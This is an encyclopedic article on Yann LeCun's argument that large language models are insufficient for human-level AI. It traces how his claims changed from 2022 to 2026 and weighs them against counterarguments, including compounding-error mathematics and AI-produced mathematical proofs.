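# Yann LeCun's view that large language models are an off-ramp on the way to human-level AI

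## What LeCun claims, and how the claim has changed since 2022

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist and one of the founders of deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that trains large neural networks on data. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. His best-known invention is the convolutional neural network, a design for recognising images that is now used in phone cameras and automatic car brakes. He spent 12 years at Meta and now chairs a start-up, AMI Labs, and is a professor at New York University.

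LeCun thinks large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are useful but will not lead to machines with the full range of human abilities. He thinks such machines will have to learn how the world behaves and how actions change it from video and other sensory data. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic think systems descended from today's models will match people soon.

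### How a large language model works

An LLM is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Given "she put the kettle on the", a well-trained network gives a high probability to "stove", a lower one to "table" and almost none to "although".

Training repeats this exercise on existing text. The network outputs its probabilities, the training program looks up the token that really follows, and it then shifts the adjustable numbers slightly so that this token would have scored higher. The text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. Researchers call this self-supervised learning. In symbols, the network gives a text of T tokens the probability

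P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

where each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Training pushes this product up across the whole collection of text.

To write, the program picks a token from the list, either the most probable one or a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. This loop, called autoregressive generation, depends on the vocabulary being finite. Much of LeCun's case grows out of a contrast between text and video. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) notes that a computer can list a probability for every word in a dictionary, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video.

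After this training, a network continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. LeCun and Manyika (2026) describe the usual methods in *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation in the journal *Dædalus*. Experts write good answers for the network to imitate. People rate its outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. If the output is a program or a mathematical proof, a computer can run or check it, and the result can replace the human rating. Some systems also generate many answers and use a second network to pick the best. LeCun says these systems are "no longer pure LLMs".

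### Three claims under one slogan

"LLMs are a dead end" can mean three different things, and evidence for one claim may not support the others. The *insufficiency claim* is that next-token prediction alone will not produce human-level AI. The *levelling-off claim* is stronger. It says that whole systems built around an LLM, with reinforcement learning, search, memory and tools added, will also stall short of human level. The *JEPA claim* is that LeCun's own design, the joint embedding predictive architecture, is a better route. This architecture predicts an abstract representation of missing data rather than the data itself.

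A researcher can hold the insufficiency claim without the JEPA claim, as Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, seems to do. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reported that Hassabis thinks current systems are "nowhere near" human-level and that the field may need one or two more breakthroughs. Hassabis still gave even odds of reaching human-level AI within the decade.

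### 2022: a proposal more than an attack

LeCun published his position paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. In the abstract, which Benzon posted on the forum LessWrong, LeCun asks how machines could learn as efficiently as humans and animals, and proposes an architecture built around a "configurable predictive world model". In his usage, a world model predicts the state of the world that would follow from the present state and a possible action. In an interview published in ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he compared the paper to laying down the basic principles of rockets without the details of how to build one.

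The lecture notes by Dawid and LeCun, based on talks he gave that July, show that he was then arguing against most of machine learning. According to the notes, supervised learning needs too many labelled examples, and reinforcement learning needs too many trials. Those trials are tolerable in a game but would be lethal in a car, which people learn to drive in about twenty hours. The notes give LLMs only a few sentences, saying that they give "an illusion of reasoning", have "no understanding of reality", and know only what written sources contain. The notes then set three challenges for the field: learning predictive models of the world, learning to reason, and learning to plan complex sequences of actions.

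The JEPA claim came first, or at least was the most detailed. LeCun also claimed that LLMs, along with nearly every other approach, were insufficient for human-level AI. The notes contain little about what an LLM might do with search and tools attached.

### 2024: "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end"

By the spring of 2024, LLMs dominated the industry and LeCun had begun to criticize them directly. At a Meta event in London on 9 April, he said that LLMs are useful, "no question about that", but that as a route to human-level AI, "an LLM is basically an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end". The Next Web's *Meta’s AI chief* (2024) quotes the full sentence, including the opening condition about human-level AI that later retellings often omit.

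LeCun also said that systems that learn from text can never reach the human level "unless you change the architecture". This is the insufficiency claim. The off-ramp metaphor also strongly suggests the levelling-off claim, since driving further along an off-ramp does not bring you closer to the destination. In London he proposed an alternative called "objective-driven AI", which learns a world model from sensors and video and plans towards goals that people set.

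A month later he was harsher, telling the *Financial Times* that LLMs "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term" (interview excerpted in OODA Loop's *Meta AI chief says large language models will not reach human intelligence*).

### 2025: qualifications, and a problem of naming

LeCun came closest to stating the levelling-off claim outright at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. *Debating Technology*, the Forum's rough transcript of the session, records him dismissing attempts to "bolt some warts on them" so that LLMs can reason and plan a little. He said that this would need a different method. In May he made a narrower claim, ruling out human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" in an interview transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. The word "just" makes this the insufficiency claim again, in a form that many of his opponents could accept.

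Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) transcribes an 8 July interview in which the journalist Nicholas Thompson asked LeCun whether he still thought LLMs were a dead end. LeCun called that "a bit of a fake news" and said he meant a dead end for anyone trying to reach human-level AI, "in the sense that they're not sufficient". He said LLMs would keep a role because they are very good at turning thoughts into language. Thompson then asked whether LLMs would never reach human-level AI. LeCun answered that something will, but by then "we will not be able to call them LLMs anymore".

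That answer weakens the levelling-off claim, because if any system that succeeds stops counting as an LLM, no success could count against him. LeCun is more specific in the *Dædalus* conversation. He grants that generating many answers and rating them is a form of search, though "a very primitive form", and says that proper search should happen in an abstract, continuous representation and not in language. This can be tested, since a system that reached the human level while still reasoning in written tokens would prove him wrong, whether or not it was called an LLM.

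LeCun made his boldest claim for JEPA at a symposium in Seoul on 27 October. The Asia Business Daily's *Professor Yann LeCun* quotes him predicting that "JEPA-style architectures will become the mainstream".

### AMI Labs and the statements of 2026

LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). In Davos in January 2026, he cited Meta's decision to concentrate on LLMs and spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres, and said his views had made him unpopular at the company. At the RAISE Summit in Paris in July, he said that Zuckerberg had backed the world-model project, but that Meta's AI organisation had shifted in 2025 to catching up on LLMs, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). In that account, the larger problem was commercial, because he expects world models to sell first to factories,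 power plants and drug manufacturers, and Meta does not sell to such customers.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is named for Advanced Machine Intelligence, a phrase he had already used at Meta, and he pronounces "AMI" like the French word for "friend". It has its headquarters in Paris and offices in New York, Montreal and Singapore. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that the company has raised over $1 billion, with roughly 40% of its investors in Europe, 33% in the United States and 27% in Asia. LeCun therefore has a large stake in the JEPA claim being true, but that stake does not explain why he believes it, since he held the view for more than three years before the company existed.

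LeCun has been blunt in 2026. "The AI industry is completely LLM-pilled," he said in Davos, and he ruled out reaching human-level intelligence "by training LLMs or by training on text only". At Brown on 1 April he said the industry has staked hundreds of billions of dollars on LLMs reaching that level, and called the idea "complete BS". In Paris he said LLMs are "completely useless, essentially" for real signals, such as video or readings from industrial sensors, though that remark was about a kind of data rather than the route to human-level AI.

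LeCun was back in Seoul on 12 October. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports him saying there that the next breakthrough will come from systems that can understand, predict and act in the physical world, not from ever-larger language models. The 2023 lecture notes said that LLMs have "no understanding of reality", but *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports him saying in Seoul that they do not *reliably* understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions. A Chinese report of the same event, 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026), has the same qualifier. The change may matter, because a lack of reliability is much easier to fix through engineering than a lack of understanding. But both reports paraphrase him, so the one adverb is weak evidence that his view has changed.

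### What he says LLMs lack, and what he grants them

Since 2024 LeCun has repeated one list of four missing abilities.

- **Understanding the physical world.** His evidence is mostly about what nobody can buy: a domestic robot, or a "level five" car, meaning one that drives anywhere without human attention. He often adds that a cat understands its surroundings better than any AI system does.
- **Persistent memory.** This is the item he develops least. In Davos in 2025 he named it and moved on.
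- **Reasoning.** By this he means searching for an answer, for as long as the problem demands, by trying out possibilities in a mental model.
- **Planning.** Given a world model and a goal, a system should be able to work out a sequence of actions that leads to the goal, including in situations it has never met.

LeCun's statements vary on how completely LLMs lack these four abilities. In Davos he said that current systems "really don't do very well" at them, and moments later that LLMs are "not capable of any of this". In July 2025 he said only that they fall short of "the extent that we'd like". The four are also not fully independent, because reasoning and planning, as he defines them, both need a world model. Someone who defines reasoning by its results, such as a correct proof, can much more easily dispute his claim about reasoning.

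LeCun has conceded more over time about what AI can do. He uses LLMs himself, and for years he has acknowledged that they pass the bar exam, solve equations and write code. In Seoul in October 2026 he agreed that AI can prove mathematical theorems, but said robots still fail at chores that a ten-year-old manages without training. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) quotes him as saying that today's AI replays the knowledge humanity has accumulated, except in mathematics and software development.

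LeCun has an explanation for this large exception. 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) summarizes his argument that code and mathematics consist of predictable sequences of symbols, while most information about the real world does not. In 2025 he made the related point to Thompson that people do most of their thinking in their heads, but write the steps down in mathematics, and perhaps in coding. On this account, success in those two fields is weak evidence about other kinds of thinking. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish how many other kinds of work people could also write down step by step.

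### "Human-level", not "general"

LeCun is confident that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain, but he rejects the usual name for that goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the *Dædalus* conversation, he defines human-level AI as a system with all human capabilities, perhaps better than humans in some domains. He reserves "advanced machine intelligence" for the kind of intelligence found in both animals and people, which need not reach the human level.

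LeCun objects to the word "general" because he considers human intelligence specialised. He argues that evolution equipped people with what they needed to survive, and that they are poor at much else. A $30 gadget beats almost anyone at chess, and computers long ago took over the work of mathematicians who filled in tables of logarithms. He also concludes from the "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently, so no system could be good at everything and the word "general" applies to none of them.

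The choice of target determines what counts as evidence. In Davos in 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two. LeCun could concede both predictions and still keep his insufficiency and levelling-off claims, as long as no machine could also tidy a kitchen it had never seen. Hassabis sets the bar at *all* human cognitive capabilities, which is nearly as demanding. Someone who cares mainly about how AI will affect science or employment has less reason to require that it can also do housework.

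### His forecasts and when they fall due

LeCun has put dates on several of his predictions. In the best known, made at Davos in January 2025, he gave the LLM paradigm a "shelf life" of three to five years, after which "nobody in their right mind would use them anymore". The next sentence of the transcript is garbled, but it appears to limit the prediction to LLMs as the central component of an AI system. Later in the session he dropped that limit and said LLMs would not be with us in five years.

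| Date | Forecast | Falls due | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | No human-level AI within two years | January 2027 | World Economic Forum |
| January 2025 | A new paradigm emerges in three to five years | January 2028 to January 2030 | World Economic Forum |
| January 2025 | Within five years, LLMs are no longer the central component of AI systems | January 2030 | World Economic Forum |
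| July 2025 | It takes at least five years to be on a good path to human-level AI | July 2030 at the earliest | Digital Watch |
| October 2025 | Existing LLMs are obsolete within five years | October 2030 | The Asia Business Daily |
| April 2026 | At best, researchers are convinced within five years that they are on a good path | April 2031 | Brown University |

The two "good path" forecasts are easy to misread. Digital Watch, summarizing the July 2025 talk, reported that LeCun expects human-level AI in five to ten years. He did say it might arrive within a decade, but five years was his minimum for being on the right path, and at Brown he said this would be "not yet at human intelligence". He was also still giving a figure of five years after nine months had passed, which suggests a rough estimate more than a schedule. His forecasts about LLMs falling out of use leave him most open to being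 proved wrong, since anyone will be able to see by the end of 2030 whether they have.

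## Token-by-token generation: compounding errors, fixed computation and missing search

LeCun's forecast that LLMs will fall out of use rests partly on how they produce text. By March 2024 he had objected that small errors add up over a long answer, that the network does the same amount of computation for every token however hard the question is, and that nothing in the process searches for a good answer. Developers have since trained LLMs heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, and the models' mathematical work in 2026 is a hard test of all three objections.

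### Compounding errors

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a lecture at Harvard, drew a tree of all possible token sequences with a smaller tree of correct answers inside it. Each new token has some probability e of stepping outside the smaller tree. If e is the same at every step, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, a 100-token answer is right about 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004% of the time. LeCun concluded that autoregressive LLMs are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

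The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on a wrong step being final, as it is in LeCun's tree. A model that writes a wrong line and then corrects it can still end with a correct answer, so the rate of lasting errors can be lower than the rate of slips. If 1% of tokens are slips and the model later corrects 99% of them, the rate of lasting errors is 0.01%, and a 1,000-token answer succeeds about 90% of the time.

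The formula also needs e to stay constant. A version without that assumption is

P(correct) = (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

where each factor uses the probability that this token ruins an answer that was sound until then. This holds whether or not errors are independent. It shrinks exponentially if the error probabilities stay above some fixed level, but if they fall fast enough as the text grows, the product settles at a value above zero.

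Even with a constant error rate e, the formula gives a reason to keep scaling. A model succeeds half the time on tasks of ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e) steps, which is about 69 steps when e is 1% and about 693 when e is 0.1%. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy looks like a small gain on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

In practice, errors are not independent, and the evidence for this helps LeCun a little. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, asked small open models to multiply numbers without showing any working. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so mistakes earlier in the answer should not affect it. But on five-digit by five-digit problems, Llama 2-13B gave the correct last digit an average probability of 0.13 when it wrote the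 whole answer itself, and 0.43 when the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits. One mistake seems to make the next more likely, which would also make recovery harder. Because the models were small and answered without written reasoning, these results are weak evidence about today's systems.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, replied to LeCun directly. They argue that only a few "key tokens" depend on distant context or on knowledge of the world, about 9% in one measurement they cite. Grammar and the nearby words largely settle the rest. With k key tokens, their formula is

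P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non the much lower rate on the others. If k grows like the logarithm of n, reliability falls only as a power of n. If k grows like the square root of n, reliability falls faster than that, but still more slowly than LeCun's formula implies. If k stops growing, reliability stops falling.

The argument therefore depends on how k grows, which is the weakest part of the paper. If key tokens stay at 9% of all tokens, k grows in proportion to n, and the decay is still exponential, only slower. The table shows this for the simple case in which key tokens fail 1% of the time and other tokens never fail.

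| Length of answer | Every token is a key token | 9% are key tokens | √n are key tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 37% | 91% | 90% |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.004% | 40% | 73% |
| 10,000 tokens | effectively 0% | 0.01% | 37% |

Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that k grows more slowly than the text because even a book-length argument needs a limited number of critical decisions. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. Their model therefore gives good reason to doubt LeCun's curve but much weaker support for any particular replacement.

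*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) offers a more general theory, parts of which support each side. It defines a task's "reliability ceiling" as I(X;Y)/H(Y), the share of the uncertainty about the output Y that the prompt X can remove. The ceiling is 1 for a formal proof or a fully specified program, because the problem statement determines what counts as correct. It is lower for creative writing, because the prompt doesn't specify the reader's taste. No architecture can exceed the ceiling, so it isn't a reason to prefer JEPA to LLMs.

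However, Majumdar proves that token-by-token generation can reduce reliability further below the ceiling. The loss depends on how strongly distant parts of the output are linked. The accumulated error has an upper bound when the links are only short-range, and a lower bound when there are dense long-range links. Occasional checks and corrections by a perfect verifier reduce the error. If the theory is right, LeCun's worry is reasonable for long, tightly connected text that nobody can check, and much less so for proofs and code.

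### Fixed computation per token

An LLM produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers, so in LeCun's account it uses the same amount of computation for every token. In a July 2025 interview with Thompson, which Digital Watch transcribed, he gave the example of a model that has to answer a yes-or-no question in one word. The model can use no more computation on a hard question than on an easy one, he said, whereas a person would stop and think.

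Multiplication shows that he is right about a single pass. Finding the first digit of a product can require the whole calculation. Gambardella and colleagues point out that the square of 31,622,776,601,683,793,319 begins with a 9, while the square of the next whole number begins with a 1. The Llama models got the first digit of 592 × 392 right, probably by a shortcut equivalent to rounding the problem to 600 × 400, but they gave the correct last digit, which requires only multiplying 2 by 2, in only about 20% of samples.

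But a model doesn't have to answer at once. If it writes out its working first, each token of working adds another pass through the network, and each later pass can use what has been written so far. So although the computation per token is fixed, the computation per answer can grow with the difficulty of the problem. The mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) converts this, very roughly, to between 1 and 20 million tokens per result.

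LeCun's remaining objection is to reasoning in written tokens, since people do most of their thinking without writing it down. Tokens may well be a poor way to imagine how a stack of plates will fall. This objection is narrower than his original one, because it concerns how efficiently a system can think about certain subjects rather than whether it can think for longer.

### Search, and training on answers a computer can check

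LeCun wants a system to find its answer by optimisation, which means considering possible outputs, measuring each against an objective and choosing the one that scores best. "There's no search in a pure LLM," he told James Manyika in the *Dædalus* conversation. In some systems, a second network picks from many candidate answers. LeCun no longer counts these as pure LLMs, and he compared them to chess and Go programs, in which one component proposes moves, another evaluates them, and the program explores only the promising branches.

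Even this kind of search, which LeCun considers primitive, can help a great deal. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an experiment in which sampling many chains of reasoning and taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In another, a tree search raised GPT-4's success at Game of 24, a number puzzle, from 4% to 74%. Taking the most common answer works when the samples go wrong in different ways, but it fails when the model lacks a fact, because then every sample contains the same mistake.

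Reinforcement learning goes further, because it changes the model itself. Developers give the model a problem whose answer can be checked, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, and a computer checks each one. Training then makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable, and the process repeats over a huge number of problems. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun complained that paying experts to write example answers gets "ridiculously expensive" as the range of questions grows. An automatic checker avoids most of that cost, and nobody needs to know the solution in advance.

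This kind of training is relevant to all three objections. Next-token training rewards a model for matching each token of existing text, but here the reward depends on whether the whole answer works. Training therefore strengthens any behavior that makes success more likely, such as testing a guess, going back to find a mistake, or dropping an approach and starting again. The model can then search within a single stream of text, without a second network to choose the best answer.

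### The mathematics of 2026

In his Harvard slides, LeCun listed "Reasoning, planning, math" among the things that autoregressive LLMs are not good for.

Less than two and a half years later, on 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), each of which solved a long-standing open problem or made substantial progress on one. According to Hsiao's *OpenAI says next-generation model solved 10 longstanding math problems* (2026), they came from an internal version of the company's Astra model. One result concerns the number of points needed to guarantee a triangle of a single colour when every line between two points is given one of k colours. The model proved that this number grows faster than exponentially in k. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had not necessarily expected to see that problem solved in his lifetime.

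In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) called the ten results "extraordinarily impressive" but did not think LLMs were better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics. He reasoned that if they were, their speed would already have produced a flood of results. He also noted that nearly all the most famous problems they had solved were settled by counterexamples rather than by proofs of general statements. That pattern would fit LeCun's view, since generating and testing candidates is a natural way to find a counterexample.

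Eight weeks later, on 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model, with full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. Leech and colleagues counted only 78 counterexamples, or 21%. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14, a low failure rate for arguments of this length. Gowers had warned that his post might soon be interesting mainly as a record of early August. His more cautious point still holds, though, since the model produced nothing publishable on about nine in ten of the problems.

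On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the number of primes up to n never differs from a known estimate by much more than √n. LeCun was not alone in underestimating the technology. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

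Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The proof has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all of it and ran two independently written proof-checking programs on it, which found no errors.

By LeCun's formula, a system with an even chance of writing 17 million correct lines without ever correcting one could make at most about one error in 25 million lines. Claude is very unlikely to be that accurate. More likely, Lean exposed the bad lines and Claude rewrote them, so the proof is evidence for the power of repair more than for a tiny error rate. The length exaggerates the achievement somewhat, since by 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, had rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines. But without repairs,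 an even chance of writing even the shorter proof correctly would require an error rate below about one line in 110,000.

By his own account, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge saw that two ideas from a simpler setting might combine and guided the work to the right analogous case. After that, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Because the work took months of conversation with an expert, it is poor evidence that an LLM can plan a long research project alone. Although people still chose the problems, the October results are better evidence, because most came from one prompt to one agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

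The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that it shows little about general intelligence. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) gives Alpöge much of the credit and adds that the work depended on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people built over many years. Medicine and business have nothing like it. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, which didn't generalise to much else.

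Marcus is right about the Riemann proof, but his argument fits the October results less well. OpenAI got most of those without an expert guiding the work, and only 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. Formal checking does improve reliability. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, observed that no AI result with a Lean certificate had so far needed to be retracted, while several without one had. But most of the uncertified proofs have held up too, so a model can complete a long argument correctly in ordinary mathematical prose. The comparison with Deep Blue is also strained, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while the models that prove theorems can write software and answer questions about tax.

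Mathematics and code differ from contracts and wedding plans in that a computer can check the result, as LeCun himself pointed out to Manyika. All four are sequences of discrete symbols, so discreteness, LeCun's own explanation for why LLMs do better at mathematics and code, can't be the whole explanation. If it is what matters, LLMs should stall wherever the data are continuous. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, instead expects them to improve at whatever someone finds a way to test, as they should if checking is what matters.

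### Does "pure LLM" still describe anything?

No leading chatbot since ChatGPT has been a pure LLM, if that means a network trained only to predict the next token and then asked for a single answer. Today's systems add human ratings, reinforcement learning, long written reasoning and tools. LeCun's own test, whether a separate network picks among many candidate answers, is harder to apply. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the October proofs, so outsiders cannot tell how much selection went into the rest.

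Given this distinction, the proofs do not refute LeCun's claim that next-token prediction is insufficient. Next-token prediction alone did not produce them, and few of his opponents would say that it could have. But the distinction does not save his 2024 argument that compounding errors could not be fixed without a major redesign. In London a few weeks after making that argument, he said the architecture had to change. Developers have since changed the training, let the models write far more before they answer, and connected them to programs that check their work, but as far as the companies have disclosed, the network at the centre still produces one token after another.

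LeCun could reply that all this amounts to a major redesign, and he comes close to saying so when he stops calling systems that search "LLMs". But in that case the companies he criticises have already made the redesign, and "an LLM is an off-ramp" no longer applies to what they are building. His objections are still strong for long pieces of work that nobody can check easily, such as a business strategy or a course of medical treatment. Reinforcement learning is also hardest to apply to such work, because developers who can't tell good answers from bad ones can't reliably reward the good ones.

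## Text as training data, and whether progress is levelling off

LeCun also thinks text contains too little about the world for a network trained on text alone to reach human-level intelligence, however well it searched and planned. He adds that developers are running out of text, which gives him a reason to expect progress to level off.

### The child and the text collection

LeCun likes to compare the text that trains an LLM with what a small child sees. LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, the slides of a talk at New York University, gave these figures:

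Text: 3 × 10¹³ tokens × 3 bytes = 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

Child: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million nerve fibres × 1 byte per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

The 16,000 hours are a child's waking time up to the age of four, about eleven hours a day, and the fibres are in the two optic nerves. The multiplication is correct, but a smaller figure on the same slide is wrong. LeCun says a person reading 250 words a minute for 12 hours a day would need 450,000 years to read the text, but his count of 20 trillion words gives about 300,000 years. He seems to have used the number of tokens instead of the number of words.

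Eighteen months earlier, in his Harvard slides, LeCun had reached a much more dramatic result from the same comparison.

| | March 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Text, in tokens | 10 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Text, in bytes | 2 × 10¹³ | 9 × 10¹³ |
| Rate through the optic nerves | 20 megabytes per second | 2 megabytes per second |
| Seen by age four, in bytes | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ |
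| Child's data divided by text | about 58 | about 1.3 |

The lower rate is probably more accurate. A forum post, *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, checked the older figure and found an estimate equivalent to about 2 megabytes per second. Press reports sometimes mix the two versions. The Decoder, covering a debate between LeCun and the Google DeepMind physicist Adam Brown, pairs 20 megabytes per second with a total of 10¹⁴ bytes, a tenth of what that rate would give.

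In 2024 LeCun could say that LLMs had seen far less data than a toddler. On the revised 2025 figures they have seen about the same amount, and developers can add more text, while the child's four years are fixed. His argument therefore now has to rest on the kind of data rather than the quantity. He made roughly that argument in Paris in July 2026, when he described what the child sees as redundant but dense with information about how the world works, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

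### What a byte is worth

A child who stares at a bedroom wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes of visual data by LeCun's count, but learns almost nothing. The *Highlights* post guesses that the real information content of vision is orders of magnitude below the raw figure. Text is also redundant, but probably less so, because writers leave out most of what readers could guess.

Redundancy is useful because a network that learns by prediction could learn nothing from a signal if no part of it could be guessed from the rest. But this defence abandons the byte count as the measure, since it depends on the predictable structure in the data rather than the volume. LeCun designed JEPAs to drop details that they cannot predict, such as the texture of a carpet, so by his own account a large share of those 10¹⁴ bytes is useless for understanding the world.

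People born blind are a harder case for him, because they miss nearly all the data in his calculation and still reach human-level intelligence. LeCun answers in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* that "for blind children, it's touch", and he has put the bandwidth of touch close to that of vision. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that the comparison should also include deafblind people, and that anyone who counts a child's vision should also count the images in a modern model's training data.

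Blind people develop intelligence without large amounts of visual data, but this doesn't show that text is enough, because nobody has ever grown up on text alone. Blind and deafblind children still handle objects, move about and feel what happens. LeCun's position is also less strict than his arithmetic suggests, since he told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, which could be simulated.

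The comment's point about images matters more for today's systems, because the leading chatbots learn from pictures as well as text. LeCun doesn't think this overcomes their limits. Developers cut images and video into small squares and turn each one into something resembling a word, but he told Manyika that "it doesn't work that well" for predicting video.

### Sutskever's argument

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist, made the best-known case for training on text. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. He has used the example of a detective novel that stops just before the detective names the murderer. A network that has learned only which words tend to go together can narrow the next word down to a character's name, but predicting it any better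 requires working out who committed the murder.

A standard identity shows why the argument is more than an analogy. If P is the true distribution of text and Q is the network's, the average prediction error in training is

Loss = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

where H(P) is the uncertainty that no predictor could remove, and D(P‖Q) measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true ones. D is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions match. So any fact that changes what people are likely to write, whether about tides, grief or the boiling point of water, will lower the loss of a network that captures it. Training therefore rewards learning about the world, though nobody asked for it.

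The argument has two gaps. First, real training ends well before the loss reaches its minimum, and a network may achieve most of the reduction in loss through shortcuts. Second, learning a fact cannot lower the loss if nothing people write reflects it.

LeCun supports training networks by prediction more than his slogans suggest. In 2022 he called filling in blanks "our best shot at the moment" at intelligence, and he had spent at least ten years training networks to predict video in the hope that they would discover how objects move. But he doubts that enough about the world gets written down. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), Fridman argued that if someone knocks over a mug, people will joke about it, and that a network could learn from a trillion such jokes that mugs fall and break. LeCun replied that people don't need to communicate what everyone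 already knows, and that most of what babies learn is "just not present in text".

### The object on the table

Two years earlier, LeCun had given an example in a Lex Fridman Podcast interview, transcribed as *Yann LeCun*. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object will obviously move too. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," he said. He concluded that a machine trained on text, even a "GPT 5000", would never learn it.

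He was wrong about the text. Mechanics textbooks explain exactly this situation in the chapter on friction. An object moves with the surface under it as long as

a ≤ μg

where a is the acceleration of the surface, μ the coefficient of friction between the two and g the acceleration due to gravity. With μ = 0.4, the object stays put until the table accelerates at about 3.9 metres per second squared. Beyond that it slides, which is how waiters pull tablecloths out from under plates. So the books cover the case LeCun described and also the one he left out.

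He was wrong about the models as well. GPT-4, which OpenAI released 14 months after the interview, answers the question easily. The question no longer works as a test, because transcripts of the interview are online and any new model may have been trained on both the question and the answer. Models of GPT-4's generation had more trouble with less familiar problems. In a simple simulated environment, they could produce the relevant facts about separate objects but failed to combine those facts when the task was to move and place things.

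LeCun later took a more moderate position, though not in response to the table example. In the 2024 interview, he granted that an LLM can probably learn from text that nobody gets from New York to Paris by snapping their fingers, and said only that it might fail on more complex situations. His claim had shifted from "no text" to "not most of it", which is a claim about degree, and new models can gradually weaken it.

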